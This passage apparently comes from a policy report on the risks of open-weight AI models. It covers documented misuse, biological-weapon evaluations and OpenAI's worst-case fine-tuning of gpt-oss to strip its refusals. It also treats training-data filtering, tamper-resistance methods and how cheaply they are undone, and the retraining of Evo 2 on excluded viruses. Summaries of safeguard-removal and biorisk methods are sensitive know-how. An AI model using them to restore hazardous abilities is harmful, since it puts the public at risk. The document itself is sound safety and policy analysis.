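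Defenders can also use open-weight models. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that Hugging Face deployed GLM-5.2 to contain an autonomous cyberattack by OpenAI models. Still, the danger from open-weight models can grow even if they stay the same number of months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, stalled about a third of the way through an undefended network. By December, K3.1 Pro could sometimes get through all of a network with antivirus software running.

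### Recorded misuse of open-weight models

Tests show what a model could do for an attacker, but not whether anyone has used it that way. The evidence of actual misuse is strongest for synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. Casper and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. Their sources include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet.

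Open weights suit this crime because offenders can fine-tune an image model in private, run it on a home computer and pass the modified version to others. A company that hosts the model can screen requests and pictures, close accounts and report offenders. Investigators can rank only the tools they come across, and the ranking doesn't show how many offenders or images there are. But it compares kinds of tools, which the evidence on other crimes rarely does. Modified models are already in circulation, so withholding the weights of another image model of the same quality would do little to reduce the harm.

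Most evidence about criminal text models concerns their availability rather than their use. Researchers have found open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but a model's presence online doesn't show that anybody committed a crime with it. People also remove refusals in order to write fiction or test their own security. In 2024, NTIA described one possible case of criminal use, in which Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details.

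There is more evidence of use by states, but it rarely shows how the attackers ran the model. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving AI routine tasks and using it to develop malicious software. Other things may have changed over the same period, so the whole increase can't be attributed to AI. DeepSeek also runs a hosted service in addition to publishing weights. If the hackers used the service, DeepSeek could have seen their requests and blocked them, and publishing the weights made no difference to those attacks.

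*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against Asian organisations. The same uncertainty affects this case. It also closely resembles the campaign that Unit 42 documented and may be the same one, so counting both risks counting one campaign twice.

### Comparison with hosted models

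Attackers misuse hosted models too. The Chinese group APT31 used Google's Gemini to plan tests against American targets, and the attacker who broke into about 600 firewalls relied on commercial AI services. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't prevent misuse. But these cases don't show that attackers misuse hosted models more often than models with public weights, because the two kinds of misuse are discovered in different ways.

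A company that hosts a model can search its records of what users asked for and publish what it finds. Nobody has such records for a private copy, so investigators usually learn about one only if the attacker makes a mistake, as when the agent in the Unit 42 case put its operator's files on a public server.

Differences in detection rates could greatly distort the number of public cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 attackers use hosted models and 300 use downloaded ones. If companies detect and report 20% of the hosted misuse and investigators find 2% of the downloaded misuse, there would be 20 public cases involving hosted models and 6 involving downloaded ones. Hosted misuse would then look more than three times as common as downloaded misuse when it was really a third as common. With other detection rates, the same public counts could mean that hosted misuse really was more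 common, and nobody knows the real rates.

OpenAI's refusals in the Unit 42 case fit the idea that safeguards on hosted models push some attackers towards models with fewer restrictions, but one operator is weak evidence for a general pattern. Other attackers may use both, such as a strong hosted model for the parts of the work that look innocent and a private model for the rest.

Many who describe the danger have a commercial stake in the debate. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, Z.AI's next model, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, heads Nvidia, which sells the processors they run on. The AISI measurements are better evidence of the models' abilities than either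 company's opinion, since AISI has no model to sell.

### Biological weapons

Experts disagree more about biological weapons than about hacking, partly because testers can let a model attack a simulated network but can't safely let anyone try to make a weapon. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no model then available, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did. It added that information might not be the main obstacle, since producing a pathogen or toxin also takes expertise and laboratory equipment.

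The first of those claims is out of date. In an experiment that AISI describes, people without a scientific background tried to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) for those who could use advanced AI models as for those who had only the internet. The ratio of success rates is smaller. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have.

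AISI also found that models gave up to 90% better advice than human experts on what had gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. This bears on NTIA's second point, because troubleshooting is part of the practical knowledge that was supposed to keep novices out. But writing a feasible protocol is very different from carrying it out. Models struggled when AISI asked them to design plasmids, rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. For example, they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

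Open-weight models seem to be close behind closed ones on this kind of knowledge. Zhang reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting before publishing its weights in August 2025. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If the test measures the knowledge that matters for misuse, withholding gpt-oss would have kept little from an attacker who could already run the DeepSeek or Moonshot model.

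Whether any of this will lead to an attack is disputed. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Growing a pathogen doesn't fit that description, though a downloaded model may. But the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-aided biological, chemical or cyber attack as a credible concern.

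As the title implies, no such attack had yet happened. That is only weakly reassuring, because few people attempt biological attacks and a single success could kill a great many. The uncertainty matters more for a developer deciding whether to publish weights than for one offering hosted access. If a later experiment showed that a hosted model gave novices serious help with a weapon, its developer could block those requests the same day, while the developer of an open-weight model could only warn people about it.

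## Testing and hardening a model before its weights are published

Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to learn what attackers could do with them, and make that harder, before the release.

### Why tests of the shipped model mislead

Developers have often estimated the danger of an open-weight release by counting how often the model refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the version the developer ships, which a determined attacker will change. On one of their tests, which asks long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the shipped version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to comply and to know more biology, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

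The error tends to be largest for the most capable models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, measured how much more dangerous models become when their safeguards are removed. It tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights on chemistry, biology and hacking, and found that the increase in danger grew with model size.

In a worst-case test, the developer trains its own model to be as harmful as possible, measures how harmful it is, and compares it with what attackers can already get. If this version isn't dangerous enough to matter, an attacker with less skill and money shouldn't be able to make one that is. This argument depends on the developer trying as hard as any real attacker would. It also weakens over time, because the weights stay public while training methods improve.

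### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed the attacker could not afford to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that DeepSeek used for R1. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its score on a general science test. For biology, they also trained it to answer specialist questions, find mistakes in laboratory procedures and search the web. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text.

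The table compares the trained models' results with the human scores, which come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Human score | Result after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above the experts |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% (an expert at the 80th percentile); 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
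| ProtocolQA, errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% (experts) | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (an expert at the 80th percentile) | Below the experts |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | None | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | None | 0% without help, the same as o3 |

The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to allow for attackers who get past a hosted model's safeguards. The trained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored a point higher. In the model card, o3 leads on that test too, probably because the two documents report results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On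 average, gpt-oss roughly equalled o3 on these and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight model R1-0528 with web access.

In cybersecurity, the extra training barely improved the model's performance. Most of the gain in biology had come from removing refusals and adding web search, and neither helped much with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests. The trained model didn't use its browser 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

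Repeated attempts might make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that 367 tries per challenge would let the model solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of some software could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability in either field, even after this training. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues added that the release might contribute a little new biological capability but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. In the 2025 abstract, they wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release. In the ICLR conference version, Wallace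 and colleagues (2026) instead wrote that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" was limited.

### Objections to the study

The published study shows where gpt-oss stood relative to o3, but not how far either was from High. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those six. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

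This matters because o3 was itself close to the High threshold. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory procedures. The case for placing o3, and with it gpt-oss, below High therefore seems to have depended heavily on one test. An outside reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it provided information that no other test did. o3 also fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for the study, and this gives the rating some independent support. But only weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The threshold presumably lies somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, and outsiders can't check where.

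METR also had a narrow task. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR did not examine what a better-funded actor could do, and gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which others could misuse.

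Critics of marginal risk complain that the baseline moves as other open-weight models are released, and this happened during OpenAI's study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and gpt-oss generally did better. Then two Chinese companies published Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found competitive with the maliciously trained gpt-oss on biology. The same gpt-oss weights would have looked like a larger advance a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues accept that developers must also consider absolute risk.

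The researchers also probably exaggerated how far gpt-oss exceeded rival open-weight models, because they did not give the rivals any harmful training. But a patient attacker might get more from gpt-oss than they did, because they used little training data and simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Another limitation is that all the biology tests consist of questions, not laboratory work.

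Transformer criticised the lack of outside oversight of the final decision, and noted that people have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals. OpenAI still disclosed far more than its competitors. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. In their March 2026 review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Stephen Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. The British and American governments, rather than the developer, later tested Kimi K3 before its publication.

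### Removing hazardous material from the training data

A developer can also keep a model from learning harmful material in the first place. Refusal training teaches a model not to answer but leaves its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo that training. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to add it through further training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some learned from the full text and others from a filtered version. The filter first searched each document for words on a list of biological terms. About 92% of the main training text contained fewer than two of them and passed at once. A small AI model could then read the remaining documents and judge whether they were hazardous or ordinary biology. Filtering used less than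 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second check and discarded everything the word list caught, including much harmless science.

The researchers measured what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, when blind guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge, reading and common sense.

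The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The training ran for about 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the other safeguards. A company that adapted a model with that safeguard to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

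Filtering training data does not stop a model from using hazardous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. An attacker could therefore connect a filtered model to a search engine to supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, the attacker could read it without the model's help. That is only partly reassuring, because a novice may be able to find a paper but not understand it. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model trained in the subject would search better than a filtered one, as human experts do, but they knew of no test of this in large models.

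OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and used roughly half as much data from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not cut in this way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

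The two results may not conflict. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject completely, while the comparison with o4-mini mainly measures the effect of halving the material. If 1,000 documents mention a fact, halving them leaves 500, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. The models also differ greatly in size. O'Brien and colleagues' models were not competitive even with other models their size, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether more capable models need more thorough filtering. OpenAI has not disclosed how much text it removed or the details of its filter, so nobody outside the company can settle the question.

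Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It worked for a body of scientific facts that appears in a small share of documents, but in other researchers' experiments it did not reliably prevent rude or abusive text, or make models better at refusing harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such behaviour requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost anything.

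### Training a model to resist modification

A developer can train a finished model so that later changes don't easily restore its harmful abilities. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text but not of ordinary text. Other methods simulate an attacker's modifications during training and reward the model for withstanding them.

Inventors of these methods often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of models, the protection fails much sooner. Casper and colleagues report that the best resistance found by outside testers lasts only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues think the protection probably fails because training a finished model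 rarely changes its knowledge deeply, so a little more training recovers that knowledge.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simpler, well-known strategies also work against protected models, which usually still contain the harmful knowledge.

The 10,000-step figure for filtering deserves some of the same suspicion, because it comes from the people who built the filter. Casper and O'Brien led that study and are also listed first on the review, so the review is not a fully independent assessment of filtering. But they published their models, which others can attack.

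Filtering and circuit breaking can work together. Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them less able to use hazardous text that the researchers supplied, which filtering alone could not do. However, no model with either or both safeguards withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

### What hardening costs an attacker

Training steps are an awkward measure of safety because they are cheap. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or 2 cents each. At that price, several hundred steps cost less than $20. Larger models cost more per step. If the price rose in proportion to size, 10,000 steps on a model with 405 billion weights would cost about $12,000. But according to the post, nobody knows how the number of steps needed changes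 with size.

Data may be the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues took their attack text from an existing research collection that, with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make. They guess that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and find expert help, to assemble something suitable. Casper and colleagues still list it as unclear whether data is a real obstacle. It would be a smaller one if somebody published a suitable dataset, so O'Brien and colleagues kept the documents they had filtered out private as a precaution. Somebody has already trained the DNA model Evo on viral proteins, so data was evidently not much of an obstacle in that case.

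In the invented cost example, publishing weights let 200 attackers use a capability for $10,000 each. Hardening adds the cost of undoing it, so it keeps out only the attackers who can't afford the total. If undoing it costs $20, practically all 200 remain. If it costs $50,000 and 90 of the 200 have less than the $60,000 total, hardening keeps out those 90 and leaves 110. That benefit disappears if any of the 110 posts a retrained copy online. Hardening therefore protects best when a capability is expensive to restore and those who restore it would rather not share it.

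Biology fits these conditions better than cybersecurity does. Much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised, so a developer can remove it without making the model worse at most of what customers want. An attacker needs expert material to put it back, and can't easily check the retrained model's advice without laboratory work.

Hacking draws on the same skills as programming and defending computers, and Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can separate them. A developer that removed everything useful to hackers might ruin its model for programmers. In the gpt-oss study, the model's failures at hacking were mostly failures to plan, manage time and use tools, so a developer that improves those abilities for ordinary customers may also improve its model's hacking. An attacker can also set up practice targets and let a program check whether each attempt succeeded,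 which makes training data much easier to produce than in biology. Moonshot's attempt to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro evidently left much of it in place, since the published model still matched Claude Mythos 5.

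## Training data

How much a released training dataset helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker has and how hard it would be to collect the same data without the developer's help. Most openness scales put the release of training data at the top because outsiders need the data to rebuild a model or study it fully, but these scales are often wrong as rankings of danger.

### Four kinds of data

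Besides general pretraining collections and small fine-tuning sets, a developer may hold specialist scientific data (laboratory results such as the toxicity of chemicals or the effects of mutations). A developer that filters its training data may also keep a record of what it removed.

| Data | Alone | With computing power | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pretraining collection | An attacker can search it for harmful items | Enough to train a new model, at great cost | Adds little, since the weights already hold most of what it teaches |
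| Fine-tuning set | Little use beyond reading the examples | Usually too small to train a model from nothing | Can change the model's behaviour cheaply |
| Specialist scientific data | Useful to a trained scientist | Can be enough for a small specialised model | Can add an ability the model lacks |
| Record of removed material | Shows what the developer thought dangerous | Usually too small to train a model from nothing | Can restore what the developer left out |

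Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, is a good example because its developers released everything. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, published the weights, the code and a collection of 8.8 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. They trained the larger version, with 40 billion weights, on 9.3 trillion tokens of one letter each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

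6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

At $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 running at about a third of its top speed, training the larger version would cost roughly $7 million. The smaller version, with 7 billion weights and 2.4 trillion tokens, would cost about $330,000. An attacker who can't afford this can't do much with the training data, and even one who can would do better to download the finished weights for free.

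Researchers later used the genomes of just 110 viruses to change what the smaller version could do. Even if each genome were 200,000 letters long, which is longer than most viral genomes, the total would be 22 million letters, or 1/400,000 of the full collection.

Even a small dataset can be unimportant to misuse if it is easy to recreate. Someone who wants to fine-tune a voice cloner on a politician's speeches can record them from television, so withholding a ready-made set protects nobody. Data matter more when they are expensive to produce. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The experiments behind its training data took decades and cost about $12 billion. Those data are public,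 so nobody has to pay for them again, but if they were secret, cheaper processors wouldn't help an outsider train the model.

A general collection can also do harm without any model. LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION published in 2022, is a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to child sexual abuse material, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version the following year, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already made. Fewer than one in a million entries were suspect, but anyone who had downloaded the images from those links possessed illegal material, whatever their intentions and whether or not they could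 afford to train a model.

### A drug-discovery model turned towards poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, uses AI to look for new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked it to speak about how people might misuse such technology. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting experiment, in which the team changed the company's software to reward molecules it predicted to be toxic instead of penalising them as it normally did.

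In under six hours the software produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than VX. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, the team used publicly available data. Analytics India Magazine reports that the training data did not contain the nerve agents. If so, deleting known weapons from the dataset would not have prevented the result, because the ordinary toxicity data that chemists need to make safe drugs were enough.

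The team made none of the molecules, so the predictions remain untested. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review, concludes more narrowly that redirecting the software was easy, and notes that the team withheld operational detail. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the weapons expert Kosal says that making and safely handling such a compound still takes sophisticated chemistry, and that this is harder for new chemicals than for known ones.

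Withholding the details did not reduce the attention hazard, the risk that publishing the idea at all would draw others to it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* quotes the scientists' admission that "the thought had never previously struck us". The paper could show chemists elsewhere that the idea worked, but it could also show regulators and software companies, whom the team meant to warn.

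### What Evo 2 left out

Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) from Evo 2's training data to keep the open model from helping anyone design human viruses. At first the exclusion seemed to work. Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated viral proteins functioned. When people asked it to generate such viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

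In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training could undo the exclusion. They trained the 7-billion-weight version on some viruses and tested it on relatives they had held back. When the held-back virus belonged to the same genus (a group of closely related species) as the training viruses, the model predicted it as well as harmless DNA after 0.72 hours of training on one H100, or about $3 at the price above. When a whole genus was held back, the model's error fell by about 20% in one virus family but stayed above the level for harmless DNA, and it hardly changed in another family.

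Wei and colleagues also measured how well Evo 2 ranked the effects of mutations in human viruses, on a scale where 0 means no relation to laboratory results and 1 means a perfect match. Retraining the model for 28.9 hours, at a cost of about $116, raised its score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model trained on unfiltered data. They got almost the same score without retraining by reading Evo 2's internal calculations directly, so the exclusion had evidently hidden some of the ability rather than prevented it. But 0.164 is a low score, and Wei and colleagues don't consider the model a real-world threat.

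*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), the study with 110 viral genomes, found a similar result. It tested whether the retrained model could recognise mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 evade immunity, though the model had not been trained on that virus. The model scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and a specialised public tool scores 0.8, so an attacker who wanted this ability would use the specialised tool.

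In March 2026 Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, repeated the retraining in a weekend with the coding agent Claude Code, for about $760. The agent never refused. The model improved on the viruses it trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was small enough to be chance. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge that Lukosiute also had training code that another team had published in the meantime, so the agent doesn't fully explain the speed. Lukosiute's engineering experience also means the result doesn't show that a novice could do the same.

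None of these studies could compare Evo 2 with a version trained on unfiltered data, because no such version exists. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on a full protein database and others on versions without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Retraining the largest filtered model on the missing proteins cost $47 to $79 and brought it level with its unfiltered counterpart.

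The cost was higher for larger models, so it could become an obstacle for much larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding the data, since most of it is public. They trained each model only once and caution that their scores measure knowledge of viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

### Records of what a developer removed

Black and colleagues withheld their attack dataset and code, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, the removed data and the retraining code.

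Withholding training data protects it less when the same material is already public. Claude Code found that Black and colleagues had not published their viral genomes, and asked Lukosiute whether to contact them or rebuild the set. At her instruction, it rebuilt the set from public sources. It needed only a description of the missing category, because biologists had already gathered and labelled the genomes.

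Hazardous passages in ordinary text are scattered, unlabelled, through billions of pages. If a developer published a list of what its filter caught, attackers would not have to search for passages to train on. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering for text models, guesses that this search could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing for one such attack on the study's model at only about $50, so the list could be worth far more than the processor time. For an image collection, the list of removed links would be a directory of illegal pictures, which would be harmful to publish even if nobody trained a model on them.

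### Biosecurity data levels

If a model's weights are public and retraining is cheap, an attacker lacks only the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) therefore proposes controlling access to some new biological data before any developer can train on them. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much the data would probably help an AI model learn dangerous abilities.

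| Level | Data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users of a managed service that logs and limits downloads |
| BDL-2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | People whose identity the service has verified |
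| BDL-3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect people | People with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus, for families that could cause human pandemics | People who have passed screening beforehand |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their programs to it and could take out only results that had passed a check. The system's operators could also withhold the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. British and American health researchers already study patient records this way, though not to train large AI models.

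Bloomfield and colleagues say BDL-0 would contain the vast majority of biological data, but give no percentage. Counts by Maiwald and colleagues offer a rough guide. Proteins from viruses that infect people made up 0.11% of the entries in their database, and viral proteins of all kinds, together with their close relatives, made up 4.8%. The group of viruses covered by BDL-1 is broader than the first of these and narrower than the second. The rules would apply only to new data, so data that is already public would stay public.

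Restricting a small share of the training data can have a large effect. In a model with 650 million weights, removing the 0.11% raised the error on viral proteins almost two-thirds as much as removing the 4.8%. That error is an average, and the effect differed greatly between viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the loss.

The proposal could also make it safer to publish weights. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a developer has less reason to keep a filtered model closed if attackers can't get the data to restore an ability. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this, since their models mostly needed data from a virus family to do well on that family. All six people who ran the 110-genome test of Evo 2, including Black and Maiwald, also helped write the proposal, so they aren't neutral. Wei and colleagues, who had no part in the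 proposal, also found that filtering was weak and that learning across genera was hard.

### Objections to graded access

The most obvious problem with data levels is that so much data is already public. They would not have stopped Lukosiute, who used existing genomes. They would also do little about a new species whose close relatives are in public databases, because data on the relatives was enough in the tests by Wei and colleagues. They would work best for data that scientists have not yet produced, on viruses unlike those already studied. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) argues for acting early because nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web.

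The levels may also restrict the wrong data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, and they concede that they would have to revise the scheme if models can learn enough from sequences. There are signs that models can learn a good deal from them. *When (DNA) Signatures Aren't Enough* (2026) describes a study in which scientists synthesised nearly 300 virus genomes designed with DNA models, and 16 produced working viruses. Those viruses infect only bacteria, and it is unknown whether the same approach would work for viruses that infect humans.

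Scientists worry that data access controls would delay research. The US National Institutes of Health already screens requests for human genetic data, and its committees can take months. In the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise praises the proposal asks whether it would have restricted much of the early data on that virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the controls for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But someone has to declare the outbreak significant, and data are especially valuable in the weeks before its significance is clear.

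Secure computing for AI training is expensive, and small laboratories couldn't pay for it without public money. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that the most competitive AI systems learn from all available data, so every exclusion has some drawback. Black and colleagues mention vaccine design as one use that could suffer. Controlled access needn't always make research harder. American biological data are already scattered among incompatible stores, and Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) proposes a managed-access system partly to fix that.

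Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, rather than the NIH, which funds much of the research it would be judging. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and local committees would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. But they would apply only in the United States, and data cross borders easily. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can't last unless every country with major biological laboratories adopts something similar, and no agreement to do so exists.

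Withholding data can also backfire. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they kept its genetic sequence out of the public database. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests that this seemingly responsible decision may have increased the risk. At the least, withholding the sequence made it harder for other laboratories to check an alarming claim.

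### What open data let outsiders check

Thiel found the illegal images in LAION-5B because LAION had published its list of image links. Publishing the list spread the links to those images, but it also led to their removal. A company that trains an image generator on a private collection may have the same problem, and outsiders can't inspect the collection to find out.

Open data also help outsiders detect contamination, where a model's training data include the test questions. Researchers who suspected this of Alibaba's Qwen models had to infer it from the models' answers, because Alibaba had not published the training data. The training data for the DNA model Evo 2 are published, so researchers can check them directly. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) describes grouping test sequences by whether their species appears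 in the published collection and reporting results for each group. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) uses the same collection to test whether Evo 2 reproduces sequences from its training data.

Sabotage is another reason to inspect training data. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) studies attacks that give a DNA model a hidden fault by planting altered sequences in its training data. It calls for records of where data came from and who handled it. A developer can keep these records private, but customers then have to trust records they can't see.

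These benefits come mostly from general datasets, which are of little use to attackers once the weights are public. Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict only a small part of biological data, and approved auditors could still search it inside a trusted research environment. However, Thiel did not need approval to examine LAION-5B. Scientists have complained that some NIH decisions on access to genetic data seemed designed to block unpopular lines of research, and an auditor looking for a developer's mistakes could be blocked in the same way.

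## Access to a model without its weights

Hosted access lets people use a model without receiving any part of it, so the developer keeps the control it would lose by publishing the weights.

### Central access and structured access

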